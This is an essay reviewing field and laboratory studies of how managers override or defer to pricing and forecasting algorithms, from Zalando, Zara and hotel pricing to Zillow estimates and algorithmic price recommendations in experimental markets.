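The best evidence on the cost of overrides comes from Zalando, a large online fashion retailer in Europe. Its algorithm chooses a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country, and the discounted price takes effect unless someone changes it. Category managers, who might each handle a category as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, review these prices and choose products to discount further. They can only lower prices, and they apply the same discount in every country. Their overrides affect about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

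*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments in which the company discarded a random share of these overrides and kept the algorithm's price. The pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers did not know about it. Blocking their overrides raised prices by about 30% and profit by 237%.

To limit its risk, however, Zalando tested only the bottom half of the overrides, ranked by how their predicted profit margins compared with those of the algorithm's prices. The pilot therefore shows only that overrides which looked weak in advance usually were weak. The 237% figure is also hard to interpret. Average profit with the overrides in place was negative in one half of the tested products, so the percentage compares the gain with a small base.

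The larger experiment blocked every override among about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. These are the effects on products that would otherwise have had an override:

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: bottom half by predicted margin | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment: all overrides | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: bottom half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
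| Larger experiment: top half | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit by about a third, so many of the managers' changes were worth making. Blocking the worse half raised profit by 237% in one experiment and by 11% in the other, where the result was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to a smaller sample, but the two estimates are so far apart that the cost of weak overrides remains unclear. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retail, and clothes that did not sell at the higher price may have needed deeper discounts later.

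Some of the damage had little to do with how well managers judged prices, since an excellent discount for one country could harm profits in the others that received it. Some of the benefit may have come from managers' ability to exceed Zalando's limits on how far the algorithm can change a price in a week, rather than from private information. Huelden and colleagues think that many of the profitable overrides went beyond those limits, and that the algorithm's own forecast supported the larger discounts.

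They recommend blocking the overrides that the forecast predicts will do badly. This is easy to do, and the larger experiment suggests that the ranking is informative. But a filter based on the software's forecast will tend to block overrides that are right because the forecast is wrong, the kind a firm most needs from a human check.

The experiments also measured only the value of overrides, by blocking them. Managers left the other 93% of prices alone, and some of those were presumably wrong. Without an estimate of what those errors cost, Zalando's results can't establish that bad overrides cost a firm more than wrongly accepting the displayed price does.

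### Why managers override good prices

A Chinese pharmacy chain made the opposite change and gave its managers more freedom. Headquarters had used its own pricing tools to set the same prices for every store. In September 2018 it let the managers of ten stores choose prices for 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed limits. The managers had good reason to choose well because they earned a share of their store's revenue, according to an account of the research by the University of Illinois business school (Gies Business, 2024).

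In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, Wang and her co-authors report that the managers changed little for two months. Over the next two, they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and those drugs' unit sales fell by 7.5% and their revenue by 28.7%. A 5.7% price rise and a 7.5% fall in unit sales would reduce revenue by only about 2%, so the 28.7% figure may reflect how the researchers transformed daily revenue. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Experienced managers caused no significant loss, and neither did managers with many competitors nearby.

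Wang and her co-authors suggest that a price is easier to see than the customers it drives away. In a follow-up experiment, online participants raised prices less when information about demand was already on the screen than when they had to click to see it. The pharmacy managers departed from a central price rather than a fresh recommendation, so their results are better evidence of the dangers of discretion than of the software's influence.

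Zara's managers made the opposite mistake and cut prices too readily. Before they had the software, they marked clothes down when the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The software recommended prices that would maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers kept using the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override and a 10.8% larger departure from the recommended price. Franchise managers set a lower price than the software's in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%.

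The software already used the stock figures, so these overrides added no private information. They gave those figures extra weight, which is the mistake the correlation formula describes.

Workload had no consistent effect. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the own-store managers were simplifying their work by merging price categories, as they always had, and that the franchise managers were leaving the harder decisions to the software.

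Zara then added a measure of revenue to the screen, which had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers accepted recommendations. A year later, Zara added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, and acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with Zara's own stores. It rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had accepted least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had accepted most. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, since managers with extreme records often move back toward the average.

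Revenue also improved over these years, but Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so other causes are possible. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also assume that the recommended prices maximise revenue. The 2008 pilot gives some support for this on average. But they did not measure how much revenue individual overrides gained or lost, so their evidence is stronger on why managers overrode the software than on what the overrides cost.

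### When the main mistake is delay

In the nine European hotels, the largest loss came from leaving old prices in place. Garcia and colleagues modeled how managers decide whether to look at a price, copy the recommendation or work out their own price, and fitted the model to the hotels' records. They estimated that the existing arrangement, in which managers made these decisions, reduced losses from mispricing by only 1% to 3% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices by itself would have reduced them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel.

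About 80% of the improvement came from changing prices more often. This supports approving recommendations quickly and suggests that a step that slows managers down could cost more than it saves by catching errors. But no hotel handed over its pricing, so the figures depend on the model's assumptions.

In the same model, the software's information accounts for between 4% and 36% of the variation in the best price, and the manager could discover the rest. Managers rarely do so because it takes too much time and attention. Following the software is therefore sensible even for managers who could set a better price if they had more of both.

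The hotel evidence also gives a reason not to take a recommended price at face value. Changing a price takes effort for the manager but not for the software, so the vendor would like more frequent changes than the manager will make. Garcia and colleagues argue that the vendor therefore gains by exaggerating, because a manager is more likely to act on a large recommended change than on a small one. They estimate that the recommended changes are about 1.2 times as large as they should be. Managers seem to expect this. When they typed in a price themselves, they moved it by an average of 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Neither the managers nor the researchers could observe the exaggeration directly, and the researchers inferred it from the managers' behaviour.

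This affects the error-minimising weight, which was calculated on the assumption that the recommended price was right on average. Suppose the May room currently costs $160, so a recommendation of $220 is a rise of $60. If the software exaggerates changes by a factor of 1.2, the estimate behind the recommendation is a rise of $50, to $210. A manager whose own price is $180 should move four fifths of the way to $210, which gives $204. Measured against the displayed $220, that is a weight of 24/40 = 0.6. The manager who settled on $210 after seeing the same display now seems to have given the recommendation too much weight.

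### The trouble with using the same weight for every room

Although the software is usually better than people at pricing, the weight a person gives its recommendation can be right on average and wrong for most individual rooms. This is the most important reply to the case for deference. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong hypothesize that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice weighting, and it leads people to defer too much when their private information is valuable and too little when it isn't.

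In an online experiment testing the idea, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. They behaved largely as expected, and this behavior increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The task was forecasting rather than pricing, but a hotel manager faces a similar problem.

In the invented table below, the software recommends $220 for each of the three rooms. It interprets the shared data correctly but has none of the manager's private information, so the right price is $220 adjusted up or down for that information. The manager interprets the shared data less well, adds the private information and arrives at their own price of $180 for each room.

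| What only the manager knows | Manager's reading of the shared data | Own price | Right price | Price at a weight of 0.75 | Weight that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $180 | $180 | $220 | $210 | 1 |
| The chef is on leave (−$30) | $210 | $180 | $190 | $210 | 0.25 |
| A wedding party has just phoned (+$30) | $150 | $180 | $250 | $210 | 1.75 |

The manager charges $210 for all three rooms. That is $10 too low when the manager has no private information and $20 too high when the chef is away. The wedding is the most awkward case because the right price is $250, above both the manager's own price of $180 and the software's $220. The manager's private information is a reason to charge more than the software recommends, yet the manager's own price is lower. No weighted average of the two prices can reach $250, whether the manager or a rule does the averaging.

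In this example the manager doesn't need the $180. The best method is to start from $220 and add or subtract the value of the private information. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong encouraged people to do something similar, using only private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* makes a related recommendation from theory, that firms ask people how far to adjust an algorithm's forecast instead of asking for a complete one.

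This is a problem for supporters of both pricing first and deference. A manager who records $180 has mixed their private information with a less accurate reading of data the software already uses. When the software then shows $220, the obvious next step is to choose a price in between. Recording "wedding party, add $30" would preserve the useful part of the manager's judgment, which $180 alone would hide.

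Managers who adjust the software's price for private information risk counting that information twice. The hotels' vendor regularly exchanges news about local demand with its clients, so the $220 may already account for the wedding before a manager adds $30 for it. To avoid double counting, managers need to know what information the software uses. In another of their experiments, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which information the algorithm took into account, without explaining how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%.

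Another response is to divide the rooms between the software and the manager. In their fact-checking research, Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. A hotel could do the same with its 300 rates, leaving the manager time to think about the difficult ones. But software with no record of the wedding could be very confident in $220, and the manager would never review that rate.

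## The case for keeping the two prices separate and combining them by a rule

A manager's $180 and the software's $220 are two estimates of the right price for a Saturday in May. Like supporters of pricing first, supporters of separate pricing want the manager to set a price before the software can influence it. They also accept that the software's price usually deserves more weight. But they would have a formula or a second person, rather than the manager, decide how far to move from the $180, because people tend to give their own estimates too much weight.

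### What happens when people revise their own estimates

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 34 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. After entering each estimate, the students saw five others, drawn at random from other people's answers, and then gave a final estimate. In 52.5% of cases they kept their original number. Seeing the other estimates reduced their average error from 91.2 to 76.2 calories, but a simple average of all six numbers would have reduced it to 55.2.

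Another 33 students saw six estimates without knowing which food they were for. Their average error was 66.0, lower than that of the students who knew the food, although they felt less confident. They too would have done better by averaging.

In a second experiment, students knew the food and saw six estimates at once, without first entering one of their own. Their average error was 76.0, almost the same as for students who had entered a number. The trouble seems to come from having an opinion, whether or not people record it. If so, a hotel would gain little by removing the box for the manager's own price if the manager still set the final one.

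These students each had five other estimates about as good as their own, so their own deserved only a sixth of the weight. A hotel manager sees one other number and may have information that the software lacks. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that people should favour their own opinion when they are more expert than their advisers. Hiding the room and date, as the name of the food was hidden from the students, would also be a serious drawback in a hotel, because a colleague without those details could not allow for the absent chef.

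### Averaging the manager and the model

Combining the two by formula has a long history in business forecasting. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' judgments with simple statistical models in five forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either alone. On average it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also assessed a rule of 50% model and 50% manager, which needs no estimation.

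Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, likewise advises forecasters to average their own forecast with the statistical one instead of using judgment to combine them. He adds that adjusting a statistical forecast works better than revising one's own forecast after seeing a statistical one. For prices, this would favour a software-first design over a price-first one whenever a person has the final say.

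However, an equal-weight average can be less accurate than good software alone. If the manager's typical error is $20, the software's is $10, and the errors are independent, a plain average has a typical error of about $11.20, while giving the software a weight of 0.8 reduces it to about $8.90. With independent errors, a plain average beats the software only if the manager's typical error is less than √3 times the software's, or about $17.30 here. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about $13. The managers in 1990 were compared with simple database models, and software that reads every booking and every competitor's rate is probably harder to improve with a 50:50 average.

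The weights don't have to be exact. In the independent example, any weight on the software between 0.6 and 1 beats copying its price. A small weight on the manager also limits the damage from a consistent bias. At a weight of 0.2, a manager who always prices $15 too low would lower the final price by only $3. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averages can help even though experts' sales forecasts tend to be biased. It divides an expert's forecast into a part that a manager could reproduce with an equation and a part that comes from intuition.

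A manager who always moved four fifths of the way to the software's price would get the same results as the formula, so the arithmetic favours separate pricing only if managers don't do this. Suppose the manager instead copies the software's price for four rooms in five and keeps their own for the fifth, with no skill in choosing which. The average weight on advice is still 0.8, but the typical error is √(0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400), or about $12.6. People's habit of picking one number or the other, which research on advice has found, can therefore add more error than averaging the two with the wrong weights.

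Using a formula may not require excluding people from the final decision. Gupta (1994), in *Managerial Judgment and Forecast Combination*, gave 80 graduate students three sales forecasts for each of 30 districts. Students who combined the forecasts unaided had average errors 3% to 33% larger than a formula's, depending on the condition. Others saw the formula's weights on a screen and could change them. They roughly matched the formula when they had nothing useful to add, and had errors 14% to 18% smaller when they knew something relevant that the formula ignored. None of the three forecasts was their own, so they had no number to defend. A second manager combining a colleague's price with the software's would be in a similar position.

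### Asking for the adjustment instead of the price

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) treat human judgment as an input to the algorithm, which can improve its predictions even when people's own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's. They ask people only for an adjustment because a complete forecast also includes the random errors people make in interpreting data that the algorithm already uses.

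A simplified hotel example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose the software reads the shared data perfectly, but private information typically moves the right price by $20. The manager typically misreads the shared data by $20 and misjudges the effect of the private information by $15. All these quantities are independent.

| What the hotel collects from the manager | Best weight on the manager's departure from the software's price | Typical error of the final price |
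|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $20.0 |
| A complete price | 0.39 | $15.6 |
| An adjustment for private information only | 0.64 | $12.0 |

If the manager read the shared data without random error, both questions would give an error of $12. If the manager were worse at judging private information, typically missing by $30, the errors would be $17.5 and $16.6, so the choice of question would hardly matter. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove the same two patterns in their own model, and their experiments with students and online workers support them.

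Later methods let the algorithm learn how to use the human's number. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, train a forecasting model by repeatedly weighting human judgments and model predictions. They found this more accurate than several established methods, including averaging forecasts and using judgment as a model input. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use human judgment to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm, such as two Saturdays with identical bookings when a wedding party is coming on only one of them. With this method, a hotel would not have to give the manager the same weight for every room. A company that forecasts demand can fit its weights to the demand it later observes, but a hotel never learns what the right price was. It would have to fit the weights to revenue, which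 depends on much besides the price.

### Salespeople and models of themselves

The closest evidence from actual pricing comes from an American metals retailer whose salespeople quote a price for each order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a statistical model of each salesperson from their past quotes. The model had no information about a customer's mood or urgency, but it applied the salesperson's usual pricing consistently. Over eight working days and more than 2,000 quotes, salespeople saw the model's price on a random selection of quotes. They could accept it, adjust toward it or keep the original price. Profit was 11% higher on those quotes, or $10.95 per product line.

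This result supports taking a second measurement, because even a model built entirely from a person's own past decisions was useful, presumably because it was more consistent from day to day than the person. The result also weakens the argument against letting people revise, since these salespeople revised their own prices and the company still gained. They may have missed some profit, but we can't tell, because the experiment had no group whose prices were combined by a formula.

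Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated other arrangements, using an estimate of how likely customers were to accept each price. Using the model's price for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's prices. A rule that assigned each quote to either the model or the salesperson, and tended to leave complex orders to the salesperson, raised it by 7.8%. These simulated gains are not comparable with the 11%, which came from real sales. Because the rule assigns each quote in advance, only one price is produced, which saves labour but leaves no second price to compare it with.

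### When a second person breaks the tie

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared separate judgments with AI advice on a large scale, though outside pricing. In its method, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer judges the case to break the tie.

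Berger and colleagues used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers paired up people who had judged the same case without AI, calculated the answer the tree would have produced, and compared it with the answers of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

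When the AI also explained its advice, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two, and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews. The tree relies on people being able to do the task themselves, and unaided people were right about these reviews only 51.1% of the time.

The overall gain conceals a worrying result for anyone who wants a check on software. It appears in the cases where the AI and the first person disagreed:

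| Share of final answers that were right | AI right, first person wrong (21% of all cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person receives the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

When the AI was wrong in these cases, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. They had already reached the right answer before seeing the advice, and mostly kept it. But they also mostly kept their wrong answers, rejecting 66% of the AI's correct advice. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they had to solve each case from scratch, and people often made mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong.

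Out of 1,000 cases, these percentages imply 210 disagreements where the AI was right and 130 where it was wrong. Advised people would get about 175 of these 340 cases right. Tiebreakers would get about 210 right, the same number as always taking the AI's answer. On these rounded averages, the second person added human approval but no accuracy over the AI alone, though results varied between datasets.

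In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues work out when the tree can do better than that. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time, because tiebreakers overrule too many of the AI's correct answers. Strongly correlated errors remove most of the benefit, as they do with averaging.

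Whether the tree is a real check depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with advised people, tiebreakers would accept about 43 more wrong AI answers per 1,000 cases and reject about 78 fewer right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the tree is the worse choice despite its higher accuracy. This might apply to a hotel that mainly fears expensive software errors.

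The comparison is also an imperfect test of separate pricing against pricing first. People recorded an answer, saw the AI's and then revised their own within the same task in only three of the ten datasets. In four, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind. Nobody ran the tree live, and a manager who knows that a case has come up because of a disagreement may judge it differently.

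### A tolerance band for prices

A manager and a pricing program will rarely arrive at the same price to the dollar, so a hotel using the tree would need a tolerance band, the largest gap at which two prices still count as agreeing. There seems to be no published trial of this design in pricing, so the details and numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose the band is $30. The manager enters a price without seeing the software's. If the two prices are within $30, a formula combines them, for example with a weight of 0.8 on the software's price. Otherwise a second manager prices the room without seeing either number, and the hotel charges whichever of the first two prices is closer to the second manager's. If the first two prices are $180 and $220, the gap is $40. If the second manager then chooses $205, the hotel charges $220. It could instead charge the middle of the three prices,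 $205, which would let the second manager improve on both earlier prices instead of choosing between them.

The band works much better against large errors than small ones. If the manager's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of $20 and are independent of the software's, a $30 band would send these shares of rooms to the second manager:

| Software's error | Share sent to the second manager |
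|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| $20 | 31% |
| $40 | 69% |
| $60 | 93% |

If the software's typical error is $10, about 18% of all rooms would fall outside the band, or 54 of the manager's 300 rates. Narrowing the band to $20 would catch more errors, but about 111 rates would fall outside it, taking more of the second managers' time. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. Experienced staff would be the best tiebreakers, because Berger and colleagues found that the tree did worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker was a weak performer.

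Inside the band, the exact formula matters little. Even at the full $30 gap, giving the software's price a weight of 0.8 moves the final price only $6 from it. Some evidence supports ignoring small disagreements. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite a 2005 study by Nikolopoulos and others in which large human adjustments to statistical sales forecasts improved accuracy and small ones did not.

Private information is harder to handle. If the first manager took the wedding party's phone call, the second manager doesn't know about it and may side with the software for that reason. The first manager should therefore leave the second a note that mentions the wedding but not the price.

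Two prices can also agree because the manager's mistake offsets what the manager knows. Suppose the manager misreads the bookings as supporting a price of $185, adds $30 for the wedding and enters $215. Because that is only $5 from the software's $220, no second manager reviews it, and the hotel charges $219 when the right price was $250. If the hotel had asked for the adjustment separately, the $30 would have been on record, and the manager could have entered it without seeing the $220.

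## How far displayed prices move the prices people set

Asking people to set a price before they see the software's recommendation matters more when the recommendation would strongly affect their final price. A hotel manager might have $180 in mind when the software recommends $220. If displayed prices typically move people a sixth of the way from their own price to the displayed one, the manager would charge about $187, and pricing first would have little influence to remove. If they move people three quarters of the way, the manager would charge $210. Studies of real markets have found effects of both sizes.

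### A recommended price varied at random

Recommended prices and sellers' own prices both tend to be higher for more valuable items, so they would rise together even if sellers ignored the recommendations. Fong, Manchanda and Song avoided this problem in *How Effective is Suggested Pricing?*, a field experiment on an e-commerce platform where sellers set their own prices. They varied whether sellers received a recommended price and how high it was. A 30% change in the recommended price moved listing prices by 5% in the same direction.

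The ratio is 5/30, or about 0.17, which is an anchoring index calculated from percentages instead of dollars. Some of that 0.17 may reflect sensible trust in the platform's estimate rather than anchoring. The experimental change carried no information about the item, but sellers presumably could not separate it from the real estimate, so anyone who trusted the estimate would have responded to both.

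Suppose a seller's own price and the platform's estimate each typically miss by 20%, and their errors are independent. The seller should then give the platform's number a weight of 0.5, so a response of 0.17 is too weak. If the platform's estimate instead typically misses by 60%, the right weight is 400 / (400 + 3,600), or 0.1, and sellers responded slightly too much. In the experiment, anchoring therefore accounted for at most 0.17 on average, and possibly for none of that response.

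The recommended price had more influence on new sellers and on items that were not new, which are harder to price. This fits sensible learning, because people who know less should rely more on advice. It fits anchoring equally well, because someone with only a vague idea of an item's value has little reason to reject the displayed number. Both explanations also fit the property appraisers who followed an anonymous colleague's valuation only in an unfamiliar area.

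Lower recommended prices made items more likely to sell and increased sellers' revenue. Many sellers had apparently been asking too much, and lowering their prices in response helped them, whether or not the effect was anchoring. A procedure that shielded their prices from the platform's influence might have cost these sellers money. Revenue is not an exact measure of benefit, though, because sellers keep the items they don't sell.

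A cheaper bicycle might also sell only by taking a buyer from another seller. If so, the gain would disappear once every seller received lower recommendations. Fong, Manchanda and Song ran a second experiment to examine this and concluded that their results would probably hold across the whole market.

### Used cars in Pakistan

Hasanain, Nakamura and Tariq (2024), in *Spillovers and Adjustments under Information and Search Frictions*, found that displayed prices moved sellers' prices less on PakWheels, a Pakistani used-car website. Pakistan has no public database of what cars actually sell for, so sellers have little information to guide their prices. The researchers built a machine-learning model to estimate each car's sale price, and the site showed the estimate privately to randomly chosen sellers. Nakamura, Hasanain and Tariq (2022) planned the trial for February to April 2022, and the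 analysis covers almost 118,000 listings.

Sellers can also see one another's asking prices, so an estimate shown to one seller may affect others. To measure this, the researchers divided the cars into 68 groups by make and model. In some groups no seller saw an estimate, in others half did, and in the rest 90% did.

In groups where half the sellers saw the estimate, the gap between those sellers' asking prices and the estimate was about 11% smaller than in groups where nobody saw it. This corresponds very roughly to a weight on advice of 0.11, since that weight is the share of the gap a person closes. But the gap was also 7% or 8% smaller among sellers in the same groups who had not seen the estimate, so seeing it added only about 3%.

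Even that 3% is doubtful, because the researchers found a difference of about 2% when they ran the same analysis on listings from before the trial, which the estimate could not have affected. The 2% difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers think that the other sellers copied the visible prices of competitors who had seen the estimate. A survey supports this explanation, since only sellers who had seen the estimate changed their beliefs about what cars were worth. The results from groups where 90% of sellers saw it fit less well. Sellers there had more adjusted prices to copy, yet the gap shrank by only about 3% among those who saw the estimate, and that result was not statistically significant. If sellers do copy these prices, comparing sellers who see a number with sellers who don't will understate its effect on the market.

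Seeing the estimate changed the prices sellers expected to get more than the prices they asked. In the survey, sellers who had seen the estimate expected a price 22% closer to it than those who had not. An asking price is an opening offer, so a seller who expects less for a car can leave the advertised price alone and plan to accept a lower bid. Sellers who had seen the estimate were willing to come down by about 5,600 rupees more than those who had not. Saving effort would not by itself have changed what sellers believed, but anchoring could have.

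The estimate did not clearly help the sellers who received it. They were no more likely to sell than sellers in groups without it, while the sellers around them did slightly better. Nakamura (2023) reports in *Information and Communication Technologies and Online Platforms in Developing Economies* that those neighbouring sellers also attracted more page views. The sellers with estimates bought slightly less advertising, which may have offset any benefit from better prices. Sellers reported a sale for only a third of listings, so the evidence is weaker on outcomes than on asking prices.

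### Zillow's estimate and the price of a house

The strongest effect of displayed prices on the prices people set comes from the American housing market. Fu and colleagues recorded Zillow's price estimates, called Zestimates, for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main difficulty was that rising local demand would increase both the Zestimate and the asking price, even if sellers never looked at Zillow.

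To get around this, they used three updates that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Each update changed how a home's features contributed to its Zestimate. Suppose an update raised the Zestimates of homes with garages by 4% and left the others unchanged. Buyers would presumably value a garage no more than they had the week before. If asking prices for newly listed homes with garages then rose about 3% relative to those of other homes, the new Zestimates would be the likely cause.

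Economists call the update an *instrumental variable*, something that changes one quantity and should affect another only through that change. The method fails if people change how much they value garages when Zillow does.

Fu and colleagues applied this reasoning to a long list of features at once. Among 17,364 homes listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate led to a 0.733% higher asking price. When they used only homes listed within about a month of an update, the figure fell to 0.579%. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because buyers' tastes have less time to change in a month. Both are far above the 0.17 from the e-commerce experiment. The higher one is close to the 0.72 for hotel managers who typed in their own price, although those managers had already decided that a change was worth the effort.

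Neither Zillow figure measures anchoring. Zillow updates its algorithm to make it more accurate, so if an update raises a home's Zestimate by 4%, the home is probably worth more than the old Zestimate implied. A seller who then asks for more is using new information about the home's value. An experimental change to a recommended price provides no such information, even if sellers treat it as if it did.

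The other reason is that buyers see the Zestimate too, directly below the asking price. A seller who thinks a Zestimate of $420,000 is too high can still profit by raising the asking price if buyers believe the estimate. Sellers on PakWheels didn't have this reason to follow the estimate, because buyers couldn't see it. A hotel manager whose guests see only the final rate doesn't have it either.

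Buyers also responded, but less strongly. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate led to a 0.081% higher sale price. If two similar homes both listed at $400,000 had Zestimates 10% apart, their sale prices would differ by about $3,200. This estimate excludes any effect the Zestimate had on the asking price, so its total effect on sale prices is probably larger. The estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and it became smaller and less certain when Fu and colleagues excluded the June update. They found no clear effect on whether homes sold or how quickly.

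Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied a larger sample of 120,482 home sales around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019 and also found that sale prices responded to changes in the Zestimate that had nothing to do with the home. People relied on the Zestimate more when their private information made it harder to agree on a price. Yu's explanation is that a public number helps a buyer and a seller coordinate. If each has only a rough idea of a home's value, they can settle near the one figure both can see, without either having misjudged the home.

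Yu also suggests that relying on the Zestimate may reduce racial disparities in house prices, because it is less biased than the other information people use. If so, encouraging people to stick to their own prices could do harm.

### From estimates to prices and back

A Zestimate that is 10% too high could raise the asking price by 6% or 7%. Zillow then revises its estimates for that home and similar ones nearby toward the asking price, so an error could in principle pass repeatedly between estimates and asking prices, each time appearing to have new support from the market.

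Fu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 comparable homes. They added errors averaging 20% to the Zestimates and put the homes on sale gradually. Asking prices jumped, and sale prices rose by less. Both then fell, quickly at first, and returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. The error faded because each step passed on only part of it. If each pass through the loop kept 70% of the error, for instance, a 20% error would shrink to 14%, then 9.8%, and after ten passes to 0.6%. Errors in the estimates for individual homes disappeared faster because the algorithm averages over many comparable properties, so these errors largely cancel out.

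The researchers also looked for the loop in real sales. When the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, homes already on the market sold for unexpectedly high prices in some zip codes and unexpectedly low prices in others. These differences faded within a few months, whereas they should have persisted or grown if the loop amplified them. They might have faded for reasons unrelated to Zillow, so this is stronger evidence against lasting damage than for any particular explanation of how the market corrects itself.

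Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't create persistent errors. That is reassuring for the market as a whole, but less so for someone who sells a home in the first few months after an error appears. The conclusion also depends on people passing on well under 100% of an error. If they pass on 70% per trip, half the error is gone after about two trips, but at 95% this takes 13 or 14. Pricing software that learned from the prices managers had approved could recover slowly if those managers nearly always copied its recommendations.

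Zillow is also more likely to remove a Zestimate when it is far from the asking price. Fu and colleagues count this as a guardrail because it stops some errors from spreading. But buyers and sellers who hoped to check the asking price against the Zestimate are more likely to find it missing when a large gap would have warned them.

### Markets in the laboratory

In a small laboratory market, researchers know which price is best, so they can recommend a bad one and see whether people learn to ignore it. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, had 107 people play competing firms in groups of three for ten rounds. Each chose a price between 10 and 100, and only the firm with the lowest price earned anything. These rules give everyone a reason to undercut the others, so prices should fall toward 10.

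An algorithm recommended prices that were too high. At first, people who received its advice charged more than people who didn't, especially when each received a separate recommendation. Their prices fell toward 10 as the rounds went on, but they avoided pricing above the recommendation throughout, so it remained a loose upper limit even after it had stopped keeping prices high.

This limit may be reasonable, because in a game where only the lowest price earns anything, a price above what competitors have probably been advised to charge will almost certainly lose. But if hotel managers also treat a recommended price as a maximum, they will be more likely to follow low recommendations than high ones, as the estate agents in Tucson were.

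In a second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. When firms produce less, the market price rises and they can all earn more at their customers' expense. Some participants received advice designed to steer them toward producing too little. By the end, they were producing about six fewer units than people without advice and earning higher profits. The competitive equilibrium was about 25 units.

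So bad advice lost its influence in the game where following it lost money, but not in the one where following it was profitable. The two games differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people learn from experience to discount advice only if following it is bad for them. Rebholz and colleagues see a parallel in the allegation that rent recommendations from the software company RealPage allowed American landlords to raise rents together.

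*Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) tested two other ways of recommending high prices. Three sellers repeatedly chose a price from 1 to 10, and the cheapest supplied all 30 simulated customers. The algorithm gave all three sellers the same recommended price, which contained no new information about demand. A strict version recommended 10 until someone charged less, then recommended 1 for three rounds as a punishment before returning to 10. After any disagreement, a lenient version recommended the lowest price from the previous round.

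For each one-point rise in the recommended price, sellers raised their own prices by 0.22 to 0.57 points, and they responded more to the strict algorithm than to the lenient one. Yet compared with having no recommendations, average market prices were no higher under the strict algorithm and were lower under the lenient one. Sellers kept undercutting the lenient algorithm, which lowered its recommendations in response. The cheapest seller sets the market price in such a game, so one seller who ignores the recommendation can cancel out its effect on two who follow it.

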